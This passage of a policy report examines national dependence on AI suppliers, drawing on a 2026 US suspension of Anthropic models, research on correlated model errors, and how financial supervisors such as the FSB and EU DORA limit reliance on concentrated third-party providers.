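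*‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) suggests that the June order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreign users, though nobody has shown this. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. If the suggestion is true, a quarrel that was partly about surveillance interrupted a service to people in other countries who had no part in it. That would weaken the argument that states can deal with dependence and leave surveillance aside, because negotiators who write a continuity rule that never mentions surveillance still cannot stop a supplier state from cutting off access over a dispute about it.

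### What happened to users

There is little evidence that the suspension caused harm. Few organisations can have come to rely on Fable in the three days it had been on sale, and most could return to the model they had used the week before.

The most specific complaint came from Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". These are allegations, and a company asking a court to suspend an order urgently has to claim irreparable harm. Still, the complaint shows how quickly a small software firm can make a new model central to its work.

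Cybersecurity teams probably lost more, because they had no equal replacement for Mythos. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that companies had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers caught up. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Their concern was reasonable, but they did not point to a break-in that Mythos would have prevented.

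Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that the order had suddenly cut off British hospitals, companies and researchers from Fable. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports his remark but names no hospital and describes no effect on patients. A firm selling a discharge-letter tool would probably not have switched it to a three-day-old model, and if it had, it could have switched back to the previous model.

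The June 2026 suspension was therefore an easy test. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and an order covering all its models would have left them without that option.

### Reactions outside the United States

Foreign governments worried more about how easily Washington had acted than about the damage. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, a former governor of two central banks, compared the reliance on a few models to the links between banks that made the 2008 crisis so damaging. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to diversify (The Next Web, *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to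 2008 financial crisis*).

Many politicians called for AI sovereignty, meaning that a country should control the models, computing infrastructure and data it relies on, so that a foreign government cannot withdraw them. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe called AI critical infrastructure that others could unplug. India proposed a $5 billion sovereign AI fund. Some of the plans that politicians mentioned that month predated the suspension. The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June, and Canada launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy on 4 June.

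Commentators disagree about whether Washington used a "kill switch" against its allies. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that it did, and gives two earlier examples of the risk: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services under US sanctions. Christakis replies that Americans lost access to Fable and Mythos too, so the suspension would have been a strange way to attack Europe. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) also considers the fears overblown, because ordering profitable American companies to stop selling is a costly way to put pressure on allies.

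Christakis and Reiners seem to be right about the motive. But a hospital needs a replacement whether the supplier's government is hostile or just acting in haste, so the motive does not determine how much protection the hospital needs.

Allies then tried to get promises of access. The EU held talks with the White House over access to the models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The senior EU official Roberto Viola went to Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. Viola's first request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that Viola came home without even an informal guarantee.

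Mythos was also slow to return abroad. It stayed limited to approved US organisations after 30 June, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it about three months late and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The June order probably delayed ENISA's access before it had begun. Some reports say the order cut the agency off, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official had confirmed shortly before the order that the agency had no access.

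### What each remedy would have done in 18 days

Suppose that the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, and that a hospital's letter-drafting tool ran on one of them.

A contract with a second supplier would have let the hospital keep receiving letters, but only if the firm behind the tool had prepared to switch. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data restrictions, promises to customers, validation procedures and industry rules before they move work to another model. If these checks take six weeks and the firm starts on 12 June, it finishes on 24 July, more than three weeks after the original model has returned. If the firm completes them in the spring, the hospital might be without letters for only an afternoon.

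The second supplier's nationality also matters. Another American developer would have sufficed in June, because the letter named only Anthropic. But in the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so both suppliers' newest models were subject to US government decisions. The French developer Mistral is outside US jurisdiction. Its models are less capable than the American ones, but this matters much less for writing discharge letters than for advanced cybersecurity.

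Preparation costs money, and many buyers have not thought it worthwhile. Birchall cites research by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of organisations said cost and performance outweighed concerns about sovereignty. A health ministry therefore has reason to require a tested second supplier, much as financial supervisors require exit plans from banks.

The French council recommends portability and interoperability. For the hospital, this would mean that the tool can send requests to more than one company's model, and that its instructions, examples and tests are not stored in one supplier's system. Switching models might then take a few days of work instead of six weeks. The hospital would still need another model to switch to, and somebody would still have to check the new model's letters, since the same instructions can produce different mistakes.

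An open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, would have been the most dependable fallback. A copy on the hospital's own servers, or a local company's, would have run for all 18 days whatever Lutnick decided. But the hospital would have had to decide whether to use a Chinese model. Reiners describes Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run, but the EU is increasingly wary of Chinese technology. The Chinese government could not switch off a downloaded copy, but it could discourage developers from publishing the next version. The hospital would also have had to test for faults that the developer had not disclosed.

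None of this would have replaced Mythos for a national cyber agency. Canada's cyber agency had access to Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown, according to Geist (2026). If Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic says, no downloadable model could do the same work. Publishing a model that could would solve the agency's problem, but it would also give every attacker the same capability.

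Countries had no pooled computing capacity to fall back on in June 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to share computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would triple data centre capacity over five to seven years. A shared pool, had it existed, could have offered an open-weight model to hospitals without their own machines. Data centres alone would not have been enough. The French council says that hosting an American service on French soil would not prevent the United States from having it switched off.

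Geist instead proposes a legal assurance that Canadian firms would face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion by nationality. This would have made little difference at first, when Anthropic's customers everywhere had lost the models. It could have mattered from 26 June, when approved American organisations began to get Mythos back and foreign ones had to wait. Only the US government can give such an assurance, and it would have to honour it in an emergency.

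### Sovereignty in parts

These remedies can reduce a country's dependence but not end it. Brookings finds that full self-sufficiency in AI is infeasible for almost any country. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its digital technology, which helps explain why. A country that trained its own frontier model would probably still need foreign chips.

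Brookings proposes managed interdependence, in which a country accepts relying on others but tries to control the terms and spread the risk. It also proposes modular sovereignty, in which a country controls some parts of the AI supply chain and leaves others to foreign suppliers. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, made a similar point to Birchall after the shutdown, calling sovereignty a continuum and recommending control over "key leverage points".

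For a health ministry, this could mean keeping patient records, the tool's instructions, a set of tests and one adequate open-weight model under its own control, while renting a better model for everyday use. Many countries can afford this. It helps much less with the most advanced cyber defence, where an adequate model may not be good enough and a country may have little choice but to negotiate with the supplier state.

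### What a technical standard could have changed

A technical standard could not have kept Fable running, though it could have made it easier to switch from Fable to another model. Requiring a year's notice before withdrawal would be valuable when a company retires an old model, but it would have failed here because Anthropic had no notice itself and a voluntary standard does not override a government's order.

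The useful requirements are those a buyer can meet alone. For example, a standard could require a hospital, once a year, to move all its letter-drafting to a second model within 24 hours and show that errors in drug names do not increase. A ministry could put that test in its contracts without permission from the US government or Anthropic.

Another kind of standard might make such orders less frequent. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The June dispute was largely about severity, so an agreed scale might have shortened it. Governments should be cautious about adopting a scale written by the companies they have to judge, and the Commerce Department could still disregard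 the score.

Some standards could leave foreign customers worse off. Anthropic shut out Americans as well as foreigners because it could not tell them apart, and American executives were soon asking the government to relent. The company could have cut off only foreigners if it had had a common, reliable way to check nationality, and the government would probably have faced less pressure at home to restore their access. Buyer states therefore have a good reason to keep nationality checks out of any standard on dependence.

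## Experiments on whether different models fail together

Suppose five hospitals each use a model to draft discharge letters, and each hospital's model has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they use five models that fail independently, the chance that all five fail on the same day is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. If they share one model, the chance is one in a hundred. The expected number of hospitals affected is 0.05 a day in both cases. With the shared model, at least one hospital has a problem on only 1% of days, compared with about 5% for the independent models. But on those days every hospital has the problem, and none can lend staff to the others.

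Real models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that the hospitals use five different models, all hosted by one cloud company that goes down on one day in a thousand. Each model also has failures of its own, which bring its total failure rate to 1% of days. All five then fail together on about one day in a thousand, ten million times as often as if their failures were independent. Yet the correlation between any two models' failures is only about 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. A ministry that requires a second supplier therefore needs to know how independent the two models are, because even a weak correlation can make joint failure far more likely.

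### Why firms would all choose the same algorithm

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when no unexpected shock causes the shared algorithm to fail.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that a vendor offers to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than the humans, but it gives both firms the same ranking. A random draw decides which firm hires first. That firm hires its top-ranked candidate, and the other hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its own list.

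The firm that hires second has the interesting choice. With the algorithm, it gets the algorithm's second choice if its rival has used the algorithm too. With its own evaluator, it gets a fresh opinion, which may favour somebody the algorithm undervalued. If the two methods are equally accurate, the fresh opinion is worth more, at least under the conditions that Kleinberg and Raghavan set out. If the algorithm is much more accurate, it is worth giving up the fresh opinion. Somewhere in between is a level of accuracy at which a firm facing a rival with the algorithm does equally well either way. Write E(own method, rival's method) for what a firm can expect to gain. At that level:

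E(algorithm, algorithm) = E(human, algorithm) < E(human, human)

The inequality holds because a firm has better candidates left to choose from when its rival is less accurate. If the algorithm becomes very slightly better, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, yet both would still be better off if neither adopted it.

This is a coordination problem because neither firm can solve it alone. A firm that gives up the algorithm while its rival keeps it does worse than before. Each firm would also gain by breaking an informal promise, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

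The losses may be small, however. In an example with three firms, each firm's expected hire is worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

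The analogy with states holds in one respect. A health ministry that buys the best available model considers its own patients, but not that neighbouring countries using the same model may have nowhere to turn when it fails. Ministries can therefore each make a sensible choice and still all be exposed to the same failure.

The analogy is poor in other respects. The firms lose because they compete for the same candidates, whereas hospitals in Norway and Kenya do not compete for good discharge letters. The model also leaves out sudden shocks, which states fear most. A ministry's own backup protects its hospitals whatever other ministries do, so states need an enforceable agreement mainly where one state's choice changes another's risk. This would happen, for instance, if they all picked the same backup supplier and it could not serve them all at once.

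### People whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure outcome homogenisation, the extent to which different systems fail the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, all three should wrongly reject the same applicant about once in a thousand. If all three wrongly reject the same ten applicants in a thousand, the measure is 10.

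The first experiments used groups of simple models trained on credit records and US census data. The models in some groups were all trained on the same records, while those in other groups were each trained on a separate sample from the same population. The error rates were almost identical, but the models with shared records generally failed the same people more often. An auditor who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed the difference.

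Sharing a foundation model gave less consistent results. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broader training may have kept the later models from learning quirks of the smaller dataset. In tests on text, the results depended on how the foundation model was adapted. These models were small by today's standards, but the results suggest that products don't necessarily fail alike because they share a foundation model.

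Commercial systems show a clearer pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an audit of products from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit covers eleven datasets, with three systems for each task. The table shows four of the datasets. If failures were independent, the rate at which all three systems fail would be the product of their error rates.

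| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

The three systems in the last row fail together about 260 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This result should worry a careful buyer most, because three accurate systems look like excellent protection. A few unintelligible or mislabelled recordings could produce a ratio like that, so the exact number is unreliable.

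Improvements in the systems gave less help to the people whom every system had failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, items that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier mistakes but only 10% of its improvements. Amazon's system for judging sentiment corrected 303 mistakes on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, each on an item that at least one competitor had already got right.

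Human experts also fail together. In a test on skin images, board-certified dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same images more than the models did, so replacing doctors' judgement with several models would not necessarily make mistakes coincide more often. However, the models' results were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' level of agreement did not depend on skin tone.

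### When two language models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models on about 12,000 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

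When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer on average 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Because these figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, they don't show how often two models fail together. They matter to a hospital that compares two models' letters to catch mistakes, since it would miss any mistake that appears in both.

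Using models from different companies helped only a little. Two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and, where known, features such as size. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A hospital that bought both models would, for practical purposes, have had the same mistakes from each.

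Garg, who worked on the 2025 study, and Raghavan, who worked on the hiring model, have since challenged this kind of measurement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that some questions are harder than others. Two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam without copying from each other. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement on the first leaderboard disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

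That correction can also hide real similarity. It measures a question's difficulty only by how many models fail it, so it counts a weakness that all the models share as difficulty. When Jo and colleagues examined OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them shrank to noise, then reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models. On the second leaderboard, which includes many open-weight models, the researchers found clusters that seemed to match the models' origins and concluded that some monoculture does exist.

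The dispute over the cause matters less to a hospital than to researchers. If both models get doses wrong in complicated cases because those cases are hard, the second model still fails when the hospital needs it. But the cause does affect the remedy. A second supplier with a more unusual model might correct errors that come from a shared quirk, but the hospital needs a doctor for cases that are hard for every model.

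### Newer models and coding agents

Researchers repeated these tests on newer models in 2026, with broadly similar results. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of about 2%. Chen also shows that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail.

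Chen gave a group of models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. When the questions were multiple-choice, there were none that all the models got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten. With dozens of models, one lucky guess can hide a shared failure, so the multiple-choice leaderboards may underestimate how often models fail together on open tasks such as writing letters.

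*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine language models that acted as a panel of judges. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel amounted to about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and made many of the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five different systems. On a million random inputs, at least two of the agents' 48 working programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the mistakes occurred because the agents had calculated the wrong kind of circle.

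Ron and colleagues still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 by letting three programs vote on each answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, estimated how much of the possible benefit such voting achieves. Across twelve models and 224 programming problems, groups of three or five programs achieved a little under half of the benefit they would have had if the programs failed independently. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%.

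They also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. The results may conflict because they measured which tests programs failed, while Kim and colleagues measured identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. It is not yet safe to assume that models' mistakes will become either more or less alike as the models improve.

### Outages and better shared models

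These experiments measure wrong answers, not lost service. Ron and colleagues say they did not test network outages or crashes of external tools. A data centre failure takes down two very different models if both run there, but may spare a nearly identical model in another country. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the correlations above about a suspension like the one in June 2026, which depended on who supplied the model and which government could give that company orders.

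Benchmark results also don't show when errors would occur in practice. In the five-hospital example, every hospital loses the tool on the same morning and knows it. A shared weakness, such as confusing two rare drugs, would appear in one hospital this week and another next month, whenever a patient happened to take one of them. The mistake could continue for a long time because each case looks like an isolated slip.

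A good shared model may still do less harm than several mediocre ones. Suppose the five hospitals can keep their separate models, each with a 1% daily chance of failure, or share a better one that fails on only 0.2% of days. Sharing cuts the expected number of failures across the hospitals from 0.05 a day to 0.01, but makes a failure at all five on the same day far more likely than if separate models failed independently. Separate models are better only if a joint failure does more than five times as much harm as five failures on different days. That may be true for emergency departments, which rely on one another to take patients, but it seems unlikely for discharge letters.

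The evidence on hiring is also mixed. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent, although some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. But when firms competed to fill their vacancies, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, on average, if all the firms used the same model. The firms did best with the newest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes every decision-maker more likely to exclude the same people.

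Diversity can also reduce accuracy if it brings in weaker models. Chen had every trio from a pool of 15 models vote on a set of hard questions, and on average the trio's accuracy was 10 percentage points lower than its best member's. Combining different models did help when they were about equally accurate. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model, but 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. A mixed trio beat three answers from the best model by about 3 points.

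### What a second contract would buy

A rule that only required every hospital to hold contracts with two suppliers would help most when one supplier's model is withdrawn. The similarity of the two models' mistakes would then matter little, as long as the hospital had prepared to switch and whatever stopped the first company could not also stop the second.

The rule would do much less to protect against wrong answers. The hospital would have to run both models on every letter, which a contract for emergencies does not require. With only two models, there would be no majority when they disagreed, so a person would have to settle each case. If both models made the same mistake, comparing their answers would not reveal it.

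Knowing who supplies a model tells a buyer little about which mistakes the model will make. Among the 15 models that Chen tested most closely, the average error correlation on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews other evidence to the same effect and argues that a useful audit has to compare how the models behave. A hospital may unknowingly buy the same model twice, because two software firms can rent it from one developer. At a minimum, the rule should require each firm to disclose which model its product uses.

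A better rule would also require a test. The hospital, or someone acting for it, could run both models on old cases where doctors have agreed on the correct letter, and count how often both models get a drug or dose wrong. If 300 letters produce no joint errors, the true rate of joint errors could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 letters with no joint errors.

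Few hospitals can check 3,000 letters, but a dozen health ministries could easily share the work. This is one of the better arguments for an international standard on dependence, because the result would be useful in every country that buys the same models, and no state would have to change what its police may do. The organisers would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, since developers would otherwise train their models to pass. They would also need versions in several languages, because two models that make different mistakes in English may make the same ones in Swahili.

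If every hospital chooses the same pair of models, even a well-tested one, each complies with the rule but the country still depends on two companies. One of them might be unable to take on all the other's customers overnight. No hospital can see this from its own contracts, so somebody has to collect the contracts and look at the whole sector, as financial supervisors have begun to do for banks.

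Every model on the market will make some of the same mistakes, and no combination of suppliers can catch those. An ordinary program that compares the drugs in each letter with the patient's prescriptions might catch them, because it does not rely on a language model. It would also be much cheaper than a contract with a second supplier.

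## How financial supervisors limit reliance on a few suppliers

Financial supervisors can see how many firms rely on the same supplier, which no single customer can. In the EU, they collect financial firms' lists of technology contracts, require firms to plan how they would leave their most important suppliers, and inspect some of those suppliers directly. Supervisors from the United States, China and other large economies also discuss the problem in one international body. Finance is therefore the best working precedent for an agreement to limit dependence, although these countries have agreed on much less than the EU and the UK have each put into law.

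### How the Financial Stability Board works without a treaty

The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, mostly from G20 countries. They decide by consensus, and their decisions are not binding.

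The FSB typically starts work when the country chairing the G20 asks for a report. It surveys its members, publishes a draft for comment, revises it and delivers it to the finance ministers. Later it may check what members have done. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) lists the reports that the FSB sent to the G20 in October 2026, including a peer review of emergency funding for failing banks, the final version of its advice on AI, and a study of whether the way the FSB designs policies helps members carry them out. A year earlier, the FSB had announced a shift from writing policy to monitoring how members implement it (FSB, 2025).

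This advice has some force because the authorities that agree on it also examine banks at home. A supervisor who has helped define good practice internationally will probably ask local banks about it. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the AI advice as likely to influence supervisors although it is not binding. The financial industry seems to expect this too, since its global lobby group, GFMA (2026), asked that the practices not become prescriptive rules.

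### From a warning to a list of practices

FSB (2024) listed reliance on outside suppliers among the financial weaknesses that AI might amplify, along with correlated markets, cyber risk and faulty models. According to the paper, existing rules dealt with many of these problems but might not be comprehensive enough.

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) then examined how well supervisors could monitor firms' use of AI. It drew on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on firms' use of AI, but only a few seemed to assess whether an AI service was critical. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was studying in depth how easily firms could replace such a service. That is a serious gap, because firms can use a service widely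 without depending on it.

Some of the best public figures come from the UK, where surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside companies implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers made up 44% of the providers firms named, up from 18%. But firms rated only 12% of their foundation model uses as highly material, so in 2024 the market was concentrating faster than firms were handing over essential work. The FSB's 2026 work suggests that adoption has since accelerated, so these figures may now understate the problem.

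Some investors may already rely on a single product. The FSB cites a working paper that links ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June draft, then set out twelve practices. Under the last, which covers outside suppliers, firms should record which AI suppliers they use and ask how those suppliers manage their own supply chains. For important uses, they should also have an exit strategy, such as a second supplier or a way to do the work by hand. If a supplier will not disclose enough about its model, a bank can test the model more, restrict it to minor tasks or decline to use it. Some large banks already read vendors' release notes to catch AI features added to software they bought for another purpose.

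Technical standards already play a small part in this. The FSB mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that companies can prove they meet through an outside audit. Banks can treat the certificate as evidence about a supplier's governance, though the FSB cautions that such tools are generally not tailored to finance. Banks also cannot learn from the certificate how long it would take to replace the supplier.

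The FSB published the final version of its practices on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it has more on risks from outside suppliers than the draft did, among other changes, but the practices remain voluntary. In the draft, the FSB expressly denied that it intended to set an international standard, and according to Orrick (2026), it did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models.

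Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 in August that reliance on "highly concentrated third-party service providers" made a system-wide disruption more likely, Martin reports. The letter asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for failures that hit many firms at once. In November, European Central Bank research found that a shared AI technology could expose institutions to common risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. For example, a bank that uses it to score loans and a fund that uses it to pick shares could have the same problem at the same time.

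### What EU law adds

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made much of this compulsory for banks, insurers and most other financial firms.

Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for digital services and mark those that support a critical or important function. For example, a bank that rents an AI tool to screen payments for fraud must list the vendor. Because the screening is critical, the bank must also list the subcontractors that the service depends on, which should include the model's developer. If the bank also rents a tool that drafts replies to complaints and considers it less important, it only has to list the vendor. National supervisors pass the registers to the three European authorities responsible for banking, insurance and securities markets.

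The European authorities use the registers to designate some suppliers as critical. They consider how badly a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the supplier's customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. One of the three authorities then becomes each critical supplier's lead overseer.

The lead overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. Outside the EU, it needs the supplier's consent, and the local authority must not object. The overseer can then recommend changes to security, contract terms or subcontracting. The supplier has 60 days to say it will comply or explain why it won't.

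A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day and about €180 million in total, or half a percent of annual turnover. Rejecting a recommendation does not trigger the penalty, but the overseer can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts, though this threat is least credible when the banks cannot do without the supplier.

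The European authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. Some of the cloud companies sell access to foundation models, so the overseers can reach part of the AI market through them. The specialist developers may be absent because few banks relied on them for critical work, or because the registers did not show such reliance.

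### What an exit plan can do

DORA requires banks to have an exit plan for every outside service that supports a critical or important function. A bank must work out how it would leave the supplier without interrupting its business or breaking other rules. It has to identify alternatives, decide how to transfer its data, and test and review the plan. The contract must also oblige the supplier to keep working during a reasonable transition period.

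Under a good plan for the fraud tool, the bank would name a second model, keep its instructions and test cases outside the first supplier's systems, and record how long the last trial switch took. The FSB's alternative of continuing by hand would work for complaint letters, but a bank that screens millions of payments a day could not check them by hand for long.

The transition period protects the bank when a supplier raises its prices or retires a product. It would not have bound the US government in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers lost two models in an evening. A six-month exit plan is still useful in a commercial dispute, but a bank that also fears a government order needs a plan that works within hours.

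### The British version

A 2023 UK law allows the Treasury to designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise the services the company provides to financial firms. Their rules, which took effect in January 2025, require a designated company to map its supply chain, test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and assess itself every year.

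| | EU (DORA) | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury, after consulting the regulators |
| Power over the supplier's conduct | Recommendations | Binding directions |
| Sanctions on the supplier | Daily penalty for obstruction, publicity | Public censure, limits on its services to financial firms |

British regulators have stronger formal powers than their EU counterparts because they can order a supplier to act. But they can use those powers only after a minister designates the supplier, and in January 2026 a House of Commons committee complained that the Treasury had designated none. The EU relies more on recommendations, but its law obliges supervisors to designate suppliers, and they had a list of them within a year. That obligation has so far achieved more than the British law, which only allows a minister to designate suppliers.

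### Three vendors and one model

Suppose three vendors sell fraud-screening tools to a country's banks, each with a third of the market. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl index, adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. For the vendors, the index is three times the square of 33⅓, or about 3,333. If all three vendors rent the same foundation model, its developer has a 100% share, and the index for models is 100 squared, or 10,000, the highest possible value.

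A failure of the shared model would affect all the banks, though a supervisor looking only at vendors would expect a single failure to affect a third of them. Switching one vendor to another developer's model would lower the index for models to about 5,556 and keep a third of the banks working if the original model failed.

The same thing can happen a layer further down. The FSB divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. Three vendors with equal shares could each use a different developer's model, with all three models running on one company's cloud. The index would then be 3,333 for vendors and for models but 10,000 for cloud services. Even the 3,333 for models would understate the risk of vendors giving the same wrong answers, because different models share many of their mistakes.

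The Herfindahl index also does not measure how much each service matters. An index of 10,000 is harmless if the banks use the model only to suggest meeting times, or if they can replace it in an afternoon. Supervisors therefore need to know what each service does and how long it would take to replace.

Most supervisors do not currently know which model and version each vendor's product uses. They often rely on firms' own judgement of what is critical, and authorities in different countries define AI differently. Their surveys generally leave out the AI companies, which know best who their customers are. The FSB suggests estimating the time and cost of switching suppliers, and how far firms rely on AI services from particular countries or regions. The second estimate would help most in assessing political dependence.

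DORA's registers solve only part of this. They can show the chain of subcontractors behind a critical service, but the standard form adopted in 2024 sorts services into 19 types, none of which is AI. A register of contracts also misses models that a bank has downloaded for free, and the FSB points out that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract. A flaw in one of these models could affect every bank that runs it.

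A modest international standard could fix much of this. It would give each model version a common identifier and require vendors to disclose it, along with the developer and where the model runs. Supervisors could then add up exposures across countries without seeing any bank's data or agreeing on what the model may do. Some vendors would object to revealing whose model they resell, but they could tell supervisors in confidence.

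### Whether other sectors could copy finance

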